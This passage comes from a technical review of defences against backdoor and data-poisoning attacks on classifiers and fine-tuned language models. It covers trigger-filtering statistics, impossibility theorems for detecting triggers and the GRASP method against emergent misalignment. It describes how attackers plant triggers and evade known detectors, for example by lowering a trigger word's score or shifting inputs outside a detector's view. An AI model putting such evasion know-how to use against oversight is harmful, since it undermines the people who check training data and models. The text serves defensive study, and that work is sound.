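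On CIFAR-10, however, Wang and colleagues used τ = 0.2 instead of the 0.5 that the theorem requires. At that value, 9 flips are enough, and with coin tosses this happens in 40% of rounds. The mask alone therefore can't explain the good results below. Trimming must also contribute, by keeping the changes that pass the mask small.

A second theorem gives a minimum probability that the whole network ends up close to the honest workers' solutions after enough rounds. The theorem assumes that the attacker's solution lies outside the region spanned by the honest ones. The minimum is a product of probabilities, one for each parameter, so it shrinks quickly as the network grows. Even if each parameter has a 99.9999% chance of ending up close, the minimum for a ResNet-18, which has 11.7 million parameters, is below 0.001%, so for a network of that size the theorem is more useful as an explanation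 of the method than as a guarantee.

Both theorems require an honest majority (N′ < N/2) and an α at least as large as the malicious share. The Invariant Aggregator therefore could not handle the example with one poisoned and one clean source. It would also fail if the attacker had poisoned every worker's data, because all the workers would then support the backdoor.

### Results on images, tweets and phishing emails

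Wang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, on a Twitter dataset for classifying sentiment, and on a set of phishing emails with 45 numerical features each. In the phishing attack, the malicious workers set one feature, a reputation score, to an unusual value and labelled the emails as harmless. Each experiment had 100 workers, and the attacker controlled 20% of them, or 10% on Twitter. These are the results under the edge-case attack, with clean accuracy first and ASR second:

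| Method | CIFAR-10 | Twitter | Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 67.9% / 71.7% | 72.2% / 44.0% | 99.9% / 99.9% |
| AND-mask with plain average | 67.2% / 65.5% | 65.2% / 49.3% | 99.9% / 99.9% |
| Trimmed mean alone | 68.7% / 51.2% | 72.8% / 64.0% | 99.9% / 99.9% |
| Invariant Aggregator | 67.7% / 0.1% | 68.7% / 29.6% | 99.9% / 0.0% |
| FedAvg, no attack | 71.8% / 0.0% | 73.1% / 9.5% | 99.9% / 0.0% |

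On CIFAR-10 and the phishing emails, the combination removed the backdoor almost completely, though neither part had much effect alone. FLIP, which reconstructs possible triggers, was the best competing defence that preserved accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it left an ASR of 25.0%.

The result is much weaker on Twitter, where the ASR fell only from 44.0% to 29.6% and clean accuracy fell by 3.5 points. Wang and colleagues suspect that the workers' data have too little in common, because a tweet's sentiment depends on the whole sentence rather than a few stable features. If so, the method is least useful when data vary most between workers.

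They also tested attackers who knew about the defence and enlarged their changes to the parameters that the mask let through. The ASR was 1.3% on CIFAR-10 and 33.1% on Twitter. When the attackers also coordinated their updates, it rose to 4.9% and 33.5%. The attackers never controlled more than 20% of the workers in these tests, so the results are weak evidence of how the method performs near its theoretical limit of one half.

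The comparison with FedAvg under attack understates how much accuracy the Invariant Aggregator loses. Without an attack, it reached 68.5% on CIFAR-10 and 69.1% on Twitter, which is 3.3 and 4.0 points below FedAvg. Some of this loss probably falls on honest workers with unusual data. If only one hospital treats a certain group of patients, the other hospitals' updates give little support to the changes that would help those patients, so the mask blocks those changes just as it blocks a backdoor. Wang and colleagues report only overall accuracy, which would not reveal such a loss. The median, which also discounts unusual updates, caused similar hidden damage in the federated experiment of Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues.

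## Why the trigger group cannot be identified from the data alone

Group DRO and DFR work on Waterbirds because someone has recorded the background of every picture. A defender with a poisoned dataset has no such record of the trigger. An algorithm that recovered it from the training set would solve the problem, but there is an argument that no algorithm can do so in general:

1. Methods that use group labels need to know which examples contain the trigger.
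2. The defender does not know what the trigger is.
3. Inputs and labels alone do not distinguish a trigger from an ordinary feature.
4. So the defender cannot recover the groups without some further assumption or information.

### What the methods need and what the defender knows

Group DRO and DFR need group labels for at least a representative part of the data, but these are rarely available in practice, even without an attacker, according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026). The study also tested SpRAy, which derives group labels by finding images on which a network relies on similar evidence. These labels were much less accurate on complex datasets than on a simple one, possibly because the few minority images had too little in common.

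Rough group labels may be enough, however. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) argues that practitioners can split the data into inferred environments instead of using precise group labels, even for choosing the settings. The minority group's share differed by an average of 28.7 percentage points between the two environments of a class. But this works because minority examples tend to have a high loss, and Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues showed that poisons can have an even higher loss. Inferring the groups therefore avoids the need for precise labels but requires an assumption about what the groups look like.

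The assumption that the defender doesn't know the trigger needs less argument, because the attacker chooses the trigger and has good reason to keep it secret. The argument doesn't apply to a defender who discovers the trigger, for example by finding an image stamped with it. Most of the disagreement is about whether triggers really look like ordinary features.

### Hats and tennis balls

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) planted a backdoor in ImageNet by pasting generated images of hats onto pictures of cats, without changing any labels. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained network more likely to predict "cat". A picture of a cat in a hat is unusual but possible, and its label is correct. Someone could have collected much the same dataset without intending to plant a backdoor, and the hat would then be an ordinary spurious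 feature.

An attacker may not even have to change the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues could make an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball" by adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else. They also cite an earlier finding that deer antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10. The tennis ball is a slightly awkward example, because it defines the class and so the prediction is not entirely wrong. But it does show that a small addition can change a network's predictions without any poisoned training data.

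They conclude that detecting a trigger is no different from detecting hats, backgrounds or any other spurious feature, unless the defender assumes something about the data or the attack. Their argument rests on examples rather than a proof, and it shows that *some* triggers look like ordinary features. Others, such as a checkerboard in the corner of a photograph, look artificial to anyone who knows what photographs look like, but an algorithm that has only the training set has no basis for identifying them as artificial.

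If they are right, every working defence must already contain an assumption. They looked for it in four kinds of defence and found a way for each assumption to fail:

| Assumption | Defence that relies on it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples lie apart in the network's internal representation | Searching for outliers in that representation | An attacker who knows the defence can mix them, as Qi and colleagues did |
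| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small size | Neural Cleanse | A hat breaks the size limit without looking suspicious |
| Poisoned examples do not help the network classify clean ones | Inverse self-paced learning (ISPL) | Clean-label poisons have correct labels and can help |
| The features needed for good accuracy all appear in more examples than the attacker can poison | Ensembles with a guarantee against a fixed number of poisons | Many useful features are rare, so the guarantee covers few poisons unless accuracy falls |

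Their own tests on CIFAR-10 include two of these failures. After ISPL, networks classified 85% to 86% of triggered images correctly under four dirty-label attacks, but only 71% under a clean-label attack with 10% poisons. Under a dirty-label attack with 1.5% poisons, the network classified about 20% of triggered images correctly with or without activation clustering, which relies on the internal representation. The attacker had made no special effort to evade this defence.

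### Two processes that produce the same data

A more formal argument comes from research on spurious correlations. Invariant features are those whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) showed that no method can learn them without further assumptions when the data mix several environments and don't record which one each example came from.

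Their counterexample starts from the coloured digits used to demonstrate IRM. When the two training environments are mixed in equal parts, the digit agrees with the label in 75% of the images and the colour in 85%. In the original construction, the digit determines the label and the colour then follows it. Lin and colleagues describe a second process in which the *colour* determines the label, with 15% flipped, and the digit follows the label in 80% of the images in one environment and 70% in the other. The two processes produce these shares of the mixed data:

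| Which features agree with the label | If the digit determines the label | If the colour determines the label | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.75 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.75 | 63.75% |
| Digit only | 0.75 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.75 | 11.25% |
| Colour only | 0.25 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.25 | 21.25% |
| Neither | 0.25 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.25 | 3.75% |

The products are the same, so no amount of mixed data is enough to identify the process that produced it. Adding environment labels would be enough, because in the original process only the colour's agreement with the label differs between environments, while in the other process only the digit's agreement differs.

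Theorem 1 in *ZIN* generalizes the example. For any such mixture, there is another process that produces exactly the same distribution of inputs and labels but has different invariant features. The proof exchanges the roles of the features. If v is the invariant feature, s the spurious feature and y the label, then

P(v) · P(y | v) · P(s | v, y) = P(s) · P(y | s) · P(v | s, y)

Both sides equal the joint probability of v, s and y. The left side describes a process that draws v first, then a label that depends on v, and then s, while the right side describes one that starts with s. If there are several invariant features, the proof exchanges only one of them.

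The proof uses only elementary probability, and the theorem is general because it does not depend on what the features are. Some of the alternative processes are absurd, such as one in which a lake causes a photographer's label to be "waterbird" and the bird then appears to match. But ruling out such a process takes knowledge of birds and lakes, which is not in the inputs and labels.

### Digits and colours with their roles exchanged

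Lin and colleagues then built the second dataset, in which the colour determines the label. They tested several methods on both datasets, using test images in which the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

One of the methods was environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), which makes its own environments:

1. Train a reference network with ERM.
2. Split the training examples into two environments so that the relation between the reference network's prediction and the label differs as much as possible between them.
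3. Train a new network with an invariance objective such as IRM on these environments.

*Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) describes the ideal case, in which the reference network uses only the spurious feature. The best split puts the examples where that feature agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other, and IRM then discards the feature.

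Another method, learning from failure, gives more weight to examples that a first, shortcut-prone network gets wrong. These are the test accuracies:

| Method | Given environment labels? | Digit determines the label | Colour determines the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

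EIIL does as well as IRM on the original dataset and very badly on the other. In both, the colour agrees with the label more often than the digit does, so the reference network relies mostly on the colour and EIIL removes it. Removing the colour is right only when it is spurious, but the training data have the same distribution when it is the true feature, so EIIL cannot distinguish the two cases.

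A better algorithm would not help much. A single classifier can score at most about 55% on both test sets, even if its designer knows how the features behave at test time. (This figure follows from the agreement rates and is not in *ZIN*.)

The experiment is a fair test of what EIIL's good result on the original dataset means, even if a task where colour determines a digit's label may seem contrived. EIIL succeeds on the original dataset because its built-in assumption, that the feature ERM relies on most is spurious, happens to hold there. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) found the same problem with graph data. In its example, the true and spurious parts of each graph predict the label equally well once the environments are mixed, and two methods that infer environments did worse than ERM.

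### From spurious features to triggers

*ZIN* concerns spurious features in general. Applying it to backdoors is an inference that treats the trigger as the spurious feature and the rest of the input as the true one. Suppose a dataset contains scanned tickets labelled "valid" or "invalid", and all 500 tickets with a certain stamp are labelled "invalid". The stamp may mean that the ticket has been cancelled, in which case a network should rely on it. Or an attacker may have stamped 500 valid tickets and changed their labels. The images and labels could be identical in both cases, so only someone who knows what the stamp means can tell them apart.

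The backdoor setting does not exactly match that of *ZIN*, which assumes that the true features have the same relation to the label in every environment. A dirty-label attack breaks this assumption by changing labels. This makes the problem harder for methods that infer environments, because the backdoored rule makes no errors in any subset of the data, so IRM would accept it however the defender split the poisoned dataset.

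Another difficulty arises when a dataset has a natural spurious correlation as well as a trigger. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, analysed a simple case with two spurious features of different strength. They proved that splitting the data into majority and minority examples, as EIIL does, can expose the stronger feature while the final classifier still depends on the weaker one. On a poisoned version of Waterbirds, a split based on the background might therefore leave the classifier dependent on the trigger.

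*Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) presents TIVA, a method that provably finds the invariant features without environment labels, given some assumptions. TIVA assumes that the inputs contain some attribute that is independent of the label, and that splitting the data by this attribute changes how the spurious feature relates to the label. It also assumes that every statistical independence in the data reflects the causal structure. Tan and colleagues say that their result does not violate the impossibility result in *ZIN*.

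A standard backdoor would probably not meet TIVA's requirements, because all the triggered images have the target label. Whichever attribute the defender uses to split the images, the trigger's relation to the label looks stable.

Even true environment labels may not be enough. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a linear model, no amount of data identifies the invariant features if the spurious features relate to the label in the same way in every environment. An attacker who poisons all the data sources equally creates a similar situation.

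### A theorem about detecting backdoors

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, have an impossibility result that is about backdoors directly. They consider a detector with more information than any real defender has:

1. A coin toss decides whether the training set is clean or contains a certain share of poisoned examples.
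2. The detector receives the training set and the exact probability distribution of clean data.
3. It has to say whether the training set is poisoned.

Here, a detector must have an error rate of at most α for *every* pair of clean and poisoned distributions that differ by at least 1 − β, on a scale where 0 means the distributions are identical and 1 means they have no examples in common.

If the number of possible examples is infinite, no detector can guarantee better results than a coin toss. If it is a finite but large number K, the training set must contain at least roughly

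N ≈ √(β · K · ln(1/(2α)))

examples. With β = 0.001 and an error rate of 10%, this comes to at least 10⁹⁴² examples for MNIST and 10³⁶⁹⁷ for CIFAR-10. For a small table of heart-disease records, it is about 10⁵. Extra clean examples do not help, since the detector already knows the clean distribution.

A method that could always identify which examples contain an attacker's trigger could also determine whether any do, so the theorem rules out such a method too. Pichler and colleagues give an example of how an attacker can exploit a known detector, which uses the data along only a single direction. The attacker flips the labels of half of the 150 examples and shifts the inputs so that nothing changes along that direction. The shift alters the trained classifier, but the detector's statistical test is not significant (p = 0.24).

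These numbers are enormous because the guarantee must hold for every possible distribution, including ones that look nothing like photographs. The lower bound also depends on β being above zero, which means that poisoned examples may overlap with clean ones, and it disappears when there is no overlap. A defender who knew exactly what clean data look like could spot a trigger that never occurs in them, such as a white square in a fixed position, but might miss a hat, which can appear in clean photographs. Pichler and colleagues say that their result does not rule out detection in specific scenarios, and that detectors need assumptions about the data or the attack.

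A better-known impossibility result, from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), is that an attacker who trains the network can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect. This applies to networks from an untrustworthy supplier and has little bearing on cases where the defender trains on poisoned data.

### Do real triggers stand out?

A useful trigger has to change the network's prediction on almost any input, even though it appears in only a small share of the training data. Few ordinary features have that much effect. Khaddaj and colleagues build a detection algorithm on the related assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They call a feature strong if adding one more training example with the feature greatly changes the network's output on other examples that have it. They argue that if some other feature were stronger,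 it would make a better trigger, and the defender would have no reason to single out the weaker one.

The assumption held in seven of the eight CIFAR-10 settings, where the estimated strength separated poisoned from clean images with a score of at least 97% (50% is chance). In the remaining setting, which had 5% poisons, the score was 60.9%. The strength estimates came from training on random halves of the dataset, and in that setting half of the poisons were enough for the network to learn the backdoor fully, so adding one more poisoned image made no difference. Training on random 30% subsets instead raised the score to 99.3%.

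So unusual strength is a good clue in practice, at least for the attacks tested. According to the argument, a defender needs an extra assumption, and relying on strength is one. Strength doesn't show whether a feature is malicious, since every clean dataset also has a strongest feature. Khaddaj and colleagues mention that adding a picture of a rare dog breed quickly improves accuracy on that breed, which would make the breed a strong feature. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) makes a similar assumption for ordinary spurious correlations. Its method can separate the majority group from the minority group if the spurious feature is strong enough.

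Strength is a less reliable clue when the defender looks at the trained network instead of the training data. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 315 triggers that worked like backdoors in 56 networks that nobody had poisoned. One trigger, a patch covering 0.9% of the image, made an ImageNet network assign 93.8% of the validation images to the target class. Adding the word "tomatoes" to positive test reviews made a film-review classifier label 90% of them negative. An optimization procedure found these triggers, and they need not correspond to any group of training examples, so they don't refute the strongest-feature assumption, which is about the training data.

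In a dirty-label attack, the wrong labels can reveal the poisons. Someone who checks 300 random images from a dataset with 1% poisons has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the trigger is visible, that person may recognize it and can then search for it in the rest of the data. This is a serious practical weakness of simple attacks, because finding the missing information may take only an hour or two of work. But that information still comes from outside the dataset, since the person has to know what a stop sign is to notice that one is mislabelled. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the chance of seeing a poison also falls to 26%. If the trigger is invisible, the person would see only a labelling error, and in a clean-label attack there would be no labelling error to see.

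An algorithm that looks for wrong labels may, like JTT and GEORGE, confuse poisoned examples with examples from rare groups unless it has some trusted labels or an assumption about how the two differ.

Finally, most real attacks do not use arbitrary features. Researchers have mostly tested small patches, faint overlays and rare words, and a defence that handles all of these may be good enough against an attacker who picks one from the literature. This is consistent with the impossibility results, which concern the worst case. Assuming a conventional trigger is riskier when the attacker knows the defence or builds the trigger from ordinary features, as in the malware attack on EMBER. Tao and colleagues also found natural counterparts for most of the 20 types of planted backdoor they studied, so a conventional form does not prove that a trigger is artificial.

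A defender may also be able to remove a backdoor without finding the trigger group, as both FST and Trapping and Removing did in their original tests. The argument does not apply to these methods directly, but FST still relies on assumptions about the network's features, and Trapping and Removing relies on assumptions about how early the network learns the trigger.

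## What can take the place of trigger labels

A defender without trigger labels may still know what kinds of triggers attackers tend to use, have some data from a trusted source, or be able to study how training changed the model. Any of these can partly replace trigger labels if some assumption about the attack holds.

### Scoring words and grammatical patterns

In text, a defender can treat every word in the training set as a possible trigger. He and colleagues look for words that occur with one label far more often than chance would explain. If n texts contain a word and a share p̂ of them have a certain label, the word's z-score for that label is

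z = (p̂ − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the label's share of the whole training set. The denominator is the typical size of the difference p̂ − p for a word that has nothing to do with the label.

Suppose "mb" appears in 1,000 reviews, all labeled "negative", and half of all reviews are negative. The z-score of "mb" is then 0.5/√(0.25/1,000), or about 31.6. With 100 such reviews, it would be 10. But a common, informative word can score just as high. "Dull", for example, might well appear in 10,000 reviews, 66% of them negative, which would give it a score of 32.

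He and colleagues therefore flag only words with extreme scores, roughly 18 or more standard deviations from the average. They chose this threshold after looking at the scores in preliminary experiments. They then delete every text that contains a flagged word and has the label that word predicts. For grammatical triggers, they apply the same formula to paths through a sentence's parse tree, such as the path from the whole sentence through a noun phrase to an adverb.

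They tested the method on four datasets with BERT, poisoning 20% of the training data with rare words, a fixed sentence or a grammatical structure. Two of the datasets were SST-2 and AG News. The others were OLID, a set of tweets labelled offensive or not, and QNLI, in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. This table shows the share of poisons that the word scores missed, followed by the share of clean texts they discarded:

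| Dataset | Word trigger | Sentence trigger | Syntactic trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 24.6% | 1.2% / 26.5% |
| OLID | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 3.9% | 1.2% / 1.1% |
| AG News | 0.0% / 3.6% | 0.0% / 5.5% | 25.9% / 12.1% |
| QNLI | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.3% | 0.5% / 2.9% |

The filter probably discarded so many clean reviews on SST-2 because the sentence trigger there was "I watched this movie", and those words are common in film reviews. The trigger on the other datasets was "no cross, no crown". Word scores also caught most syntactic poisons, perhaps because the paraphrases tend to begin with words such as "when" or "if".

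Filtering by grammar first and then by words kept the ASR within 1.5 points of a clean-trained model's in all eight cases with word or sentence triggers. However, a filter can remove nearly all the poisons without stopping the attack. Against the syntactic trigger on AG News, the combined filter missed 7.2% of the poisons, about 1,560 of 21,600, and the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time. Another defence, which clusters the network's internal representations, missed only 2.5% of the sentence poisons on SST-2, and the ASR stayed at 100%.

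The number of poisoned examples needed for an attack to succeed also depends on the model. On the same filtered QNLI data, the syntactic attack succeeded 19.1% of the time with BERT but 60.3% with RoBERTa, a similar model with slightly higher clean accuracy.

The combined filter discarded between 19% and 44% of the training data, including poisons, but clean accuracy hardly changed. It should also harm minority groups less than EPIc, which deletes unusual examples, because it deletes examples that agree with a strong correlation and keeps those that contradict it. He and colleagues suggest that removing natural spurious correlations may explain a small gain in accuracy on OLID. They did not report worst-group accuracy, which would have tested this.

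The scores also require only counts, so the filter doesn't depend on a network having learned the trigger. When syntactic poisons made up 1% of the QNLI data, word scores missed 0.4% of them, while the clustering defence missed 99.3%. The formula doesn't depend on whether the labels are correct, so it should also flag a clean-label trigger, although He and colleagues did not test one.

The method assumes that the list of candidates includes the trigger or something that accompanies it. When He and colleagues scored pairs of adjacent words instead of single words, the rare-word attack succeeded 100% of the time, presumably because the trigger had different neighbours in each text. They did not test writing-style triggers, and they expect defenders to need new features as attacks change. Images have no obvious equivalent of a vocabulary from which to draw candidates.

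An attacker can also lower a trigger's score by adding the trigger to correctly labelled texts. In the "mb" example, adding "mb" to 500 correctly labelled positive reviews would reduce its score from 31.6 to 12.9. A high score also does not show that a feature is malicious, as the stamped tickets example illustrates.

### Searching for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues need no list of candidates because they assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. To measure strength, they use a network's margin on an example, which is the score of the example's label minus the highest score of any other class. Let g(k) be the average margin on examples with a certain feature when the training set contains exactly k other examples with that feature. The feature's strength is

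s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A poisoned image has the attacker's label, so its margin rises as the network learns the backdoor. If the trigger were known, a defender could estimate its strength by training networks with different numbers of triggered images. For an unknown trigger, Khaddaj and colleagues estimate how much every training example affects every other:

1. Train 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the training set.
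2. For each example z, fit a linear model that predicts the margin on z from which examples were in the training half. This gives each training example a weight that measures its effect on z.
3. Search for a group of examples that raise each other's margins much more than the rest of the data does. Start from a random group and swap examples in and out as long as this improves the result. Do this 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes, from 10 to 5,120.
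4. Give each example a score based on how often it ends up in these groups, with small groups counting more.
5. Delete the 10% of examples with the highest scores and train a new network.

The third step works because adding one more image with the trigger and the label "class 0" makes a network more confident about the other poisoned images, but barely affects its confidence about clean ones.

The group with the highest value is provably the exact set of poisons if the trigger is sufficiently stronger than any other feature and the linear models are accurate enough. But finding that group exactly takes too long in practice, so the swapping procedure only approximates it.

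In tests on CIFAR-10, the method reduced the ASR of eight attacks from 16–99% to 0.8–3.6%. Inverse self-paced learning, the best competing defence, did slightly better on six of the attacks but left the other two, both clean-label attacks, with ASRs of 9.9% and 26.1%.

Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. The method deleted 10% of a 50,000-image dataset in which 1.5% of the images were poisoned, so at least 4,250 of the 5,000 deleted images were clean. Khaddaj and colleagues do not report which clean images were deleted. Images from a small natural group, such as their example of a rare dog breed, might also support one another strongly, so the method could remove the examples that group depends on.

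The algorithm separated poisoned from clean images with scores between 74% and 96%. Most of the strength estimates in the previous section did better, but they used the true list of poisoned images.

One of the eight results also depended on knowing something about the attack. In the setting where training on random halves had hidden the trigger's strength, Khaddaj and colleagues used the smaller 30% subsets and deleted 20% of the data instead of 10%. A defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate would have to try several subset sizes and train a new set of networks for each.

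Training 100,000 small networks took about a day on 16 V100 graphics processors, because each network took only 40 seconds and three could share a processor. If each network took an hour on one processor, training them all would take over 11 years of processor time. The method is therefore more useful as evidence that strength can reveal a trigger than as a practical defence for large models.

### A trusted clean set

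A trusted clean set contains examples that the defender knows are not poisoned. FST and linear probing train on such a set, and POTER compares the training data with one. FST's very different results on images and on malware showed that no single size is enough in every case.

The contents matter more than the size. This table gives the expected contents of a clean set that has the same proportions of birds and backgrounds as the Waterbirds training set:

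| Clean images | Waterbirds on land, on average | Chance of no waterbirds on land | Images with the attacker's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.6 | 56% | 0 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 31% | 0 |
| 250 | 2.9 | 5% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 | under 0.01% | 0 |

A larger clean set can supply missing minority examples but not missing triggers. A set of 50 images may contain only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. Even if none of its images were poisoned and all its labels were correct, fine-tuning on it would encourage a network to rely on the background, and accuracy on the same set would not reveal the damage. A clean set could contain the trigger only if the trigger were an ordinary object such as a hat, or if the defender knew the trigger and added it to some of the images.

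A small labelled set can be enough if it is well chosen. *Just Train Twice* reports that JTT reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.9% on Waterbirds when its settings were chosen using only 119 labelled validation images, about the same as with the full validation set. With half as many images, accuracy fell to 76.0%. But Sagawa and colleagues designed that validation set so that each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water. The 119 images therefore include about 13 waterbirds on land, whereas a random sample of the same size from the training data would include one or two.

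A clean set can also help find poisons, though it helped little in tests where the poisons did not stand out in the network's representations. He and colleagues compared their filter with DAN, which measures how far each training example's internal representation lies from those of clean validation examples. At a poisoning rate of 20%, DAN missed at most 2.4% of the poisons in 11 of 12 tests, but it missed 80.9% in the other, the syntactic attack on SST-2. On QNLI, the share of syntactic poisons it missed rose from 2.4% at a poisoning rate of 20% to 40.2% at 10% and 71.8% at 1%.

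Obtaining a clean set can be difficult too. A random sample of 1,000 images from a dataset with 1% poisons would contain about ten poisoned images, and a person checking the sample could miss clean-label ones. Data from another source avoid this problem but may differ from the training data in other ways. Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that a defender may not have any clean data in practice, and designed DPoE to work without it.

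### Choosing the settings

Even methods that need no group labels for training usually need them for choosing the settings, such as how long to train and how much weight to give to hard examples. *Just Train Twice* compares two ways of doing this, one that maximizes average accuracy on the validation set and one that maximizes worst-group accuracy. The comparison includes learning from failure and CVaR DRO, which minimizes the average loss on a fixed share of the examples, namely those with the highest loss. These are the worst-group accuracies on test images:

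| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on average | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |
| Learning from failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |

When tuned for average accuracy, all three methods had lower worst-group accuracy than ERM tuned for worst-group accuracy, which reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. Tuning for average accuracy tended to select weaker regularization and longer training.

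A defender against backdoors is in much the same position as someone who can tune only on average accuracy. Clean accuracy is easy to measure, but it hardly changes when a backdoor is removed. Measuring the attack success rate (ASR) would require triggered examples with known correct labels.

Liu, Wang and colleagues construct a substitute, which they call a pseudo development set, from the poisoned training data. It uses the two models that DPoE trains, a weak model that should learn the trigger and a main model that should learn the task:

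1. Train both models on the poisoned data.
2. Collect the examples on which the weak model is almost certain of the given label and the main model gives that label a low probability, for example below 0.2. These form the pseudo-poisoned set.
3. Collect the examples on which the main model is confident and the weak model is not. These form the pseudo-clean set.
4. Prefer settings that give the main model *low* accuracy on the pseudo-poisoned set, where the labels should be the attacker's, and high accuracy on the pseudo-clean set.

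The thresholds are strict because the sets don't need to be complete. A few hundred examples are enough if nearly all of them are of the right kind.

To justify the method, Liu, Wang and colleagues express the accuracy on the pseudo-poisoned set as

A = (1 − α) · clean accuracy + α · ASR

where α is the share of the set that is really poisoned. If α is close to 1, A is close to the ASR, as intended. This table shows A for three invented main models:

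| Main model | A if α = 90% | A if α = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor (clean accuracy 90%, ASR 10%) | 18% | 82% |
| Backdoor (clean accuracy 90%, ASR 100%) | 99% | 91% |
| Backdoor and less accurate (clean accuracy 70%, ASR 100%) | 97% | 73% |

When α is 90%, the model without a backdoor clearly has the lowest A. When α is 10%, the worst of the three models has the lowest A, although its poor accuracy might still show on the pseudo-clean set.

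α is high only if the weak model has learned the trigger. The defender wants to find settings that make the weak model learn the trigger, but can trust the measurement only after finding them. Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge this dependence by assuming a well-trained weak model in their derivation, but they do not treat it as a problem.

Suppose instead that the weak model learns the ordinary content and the main model learns the trigger. On a poisoned example, the main model then assigns high confidence to the attacker's label and the weak model does not, so the example goes into the pseudo-*clean* set. High accuracy on that set would partly reflect a working backdoor.

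The test is even less informative when the pair of models being judged also selected the examples. With two classes, a main model that gives an example's label a probability below 0.2 has misclassified that example, so its accuracy on the pseudo-poisoned set is zero by construction. To compare settings, the defender has to build the sets with one pair of models and judge the other pairs on them, which works only if the first pair separated the poisons correctly.

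In practice, the choice may not have to be very precise. On a set of offensive tweets, DPoE worked against all three triggers for a range of values of β, the influence of the weak model. But poorly chosen settings may explain the much higher ASR that Graf and colleagues found on the syntactic attack.

A defender could avoid the circularity by planting a backdoor of their own. They would add a known trigger to part of the data, train with different settings, and measure directly which settings remove that backdoor. They would then delete the examples they poisoned and train the final model with the chosen settings. This would give a real ASR, but for the defender's trigger rather than the attacker's. The mixed results of Nested PoE's prepared weak models suggest that this difference can matter.

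### The weights of a fine-tuned language model

A defender who fine-tunes a language model can look for a spurious feature in the changes to its weights. A common method of fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and learns an update ΔW with relatively few parameters. A singular value decomposition splits this update into a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

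Each part responds to one direction v in the layer's input and adds to one direction u in the layer's output. The singular value σ gives the part's size, and the parts are ordered from largest to smallest.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, propose that the largest part often corresponds to the spurious feature. Their method, GRASP, has three steps:

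1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.
2. For each ΔW, record u₁ and v₁, and discard the fine-tuned model.
3. Fine-tune the original model again, but at every step remove the part of the gradient that would change the weights along u₁v₁ᵀ.

The model keeps what it learned along that direction before fine-tuning. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prefer this to deleting the direction from the model's internal activations, because the original model may rely on it for legitimate purposes.

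They make three assumptions about the gradients from the training examples:

- The spurious feature pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, with only the strength varying.
- The task is complex, so its effect is spread over many directions.
- The push from the spurious feature is much stronger than the average push from the task, because the original model did not expect the feature and the task to go together.

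Under these assumptions, they proved a lower bound on how closely u₁ and v₁ match the spurious feature's directions u_S and v_S:

|u₁·u_S| · |v₁·v_S| ≥ 1 − 2m/(a√r) − e

Here a is the average strength of the spurious push, m is the size of the average task push, r is the number of directions the task uses, and e is an error that shrinks as the dataset grows. A value of 1 is a perfect match. Ignoring e, if the spurious push is twice as strong as the task push and the task uses 25 directions, the match is at least 0.8. If the two pushes are equally strong and the task uses four directions, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

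The three main experiments concern unwanted changes in a model's general behaviour. In two, fine-tuning on a narrow task (writing insecure code or giving bad medical advice) also makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the third, fine-tuning on financial advice from mostly right-leaning Reddit posts shifts a model's answers on other political topics.

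| Experiment and measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code: misaligned answers | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Insecure code: performance on the training task | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Medical advice: misaligned answers | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Medical advice: performance on the training task (0 to 5) | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Reddit: rightward shift on other topics | 0.137 | 0.061 |
| Reddit: quality of financial advice (0 to 5) | 0.77 | 0.99 |

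The misalignment figures exclude incoherent answers. With those included, the figure for insecure code was 59.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and still zero with GRASP.

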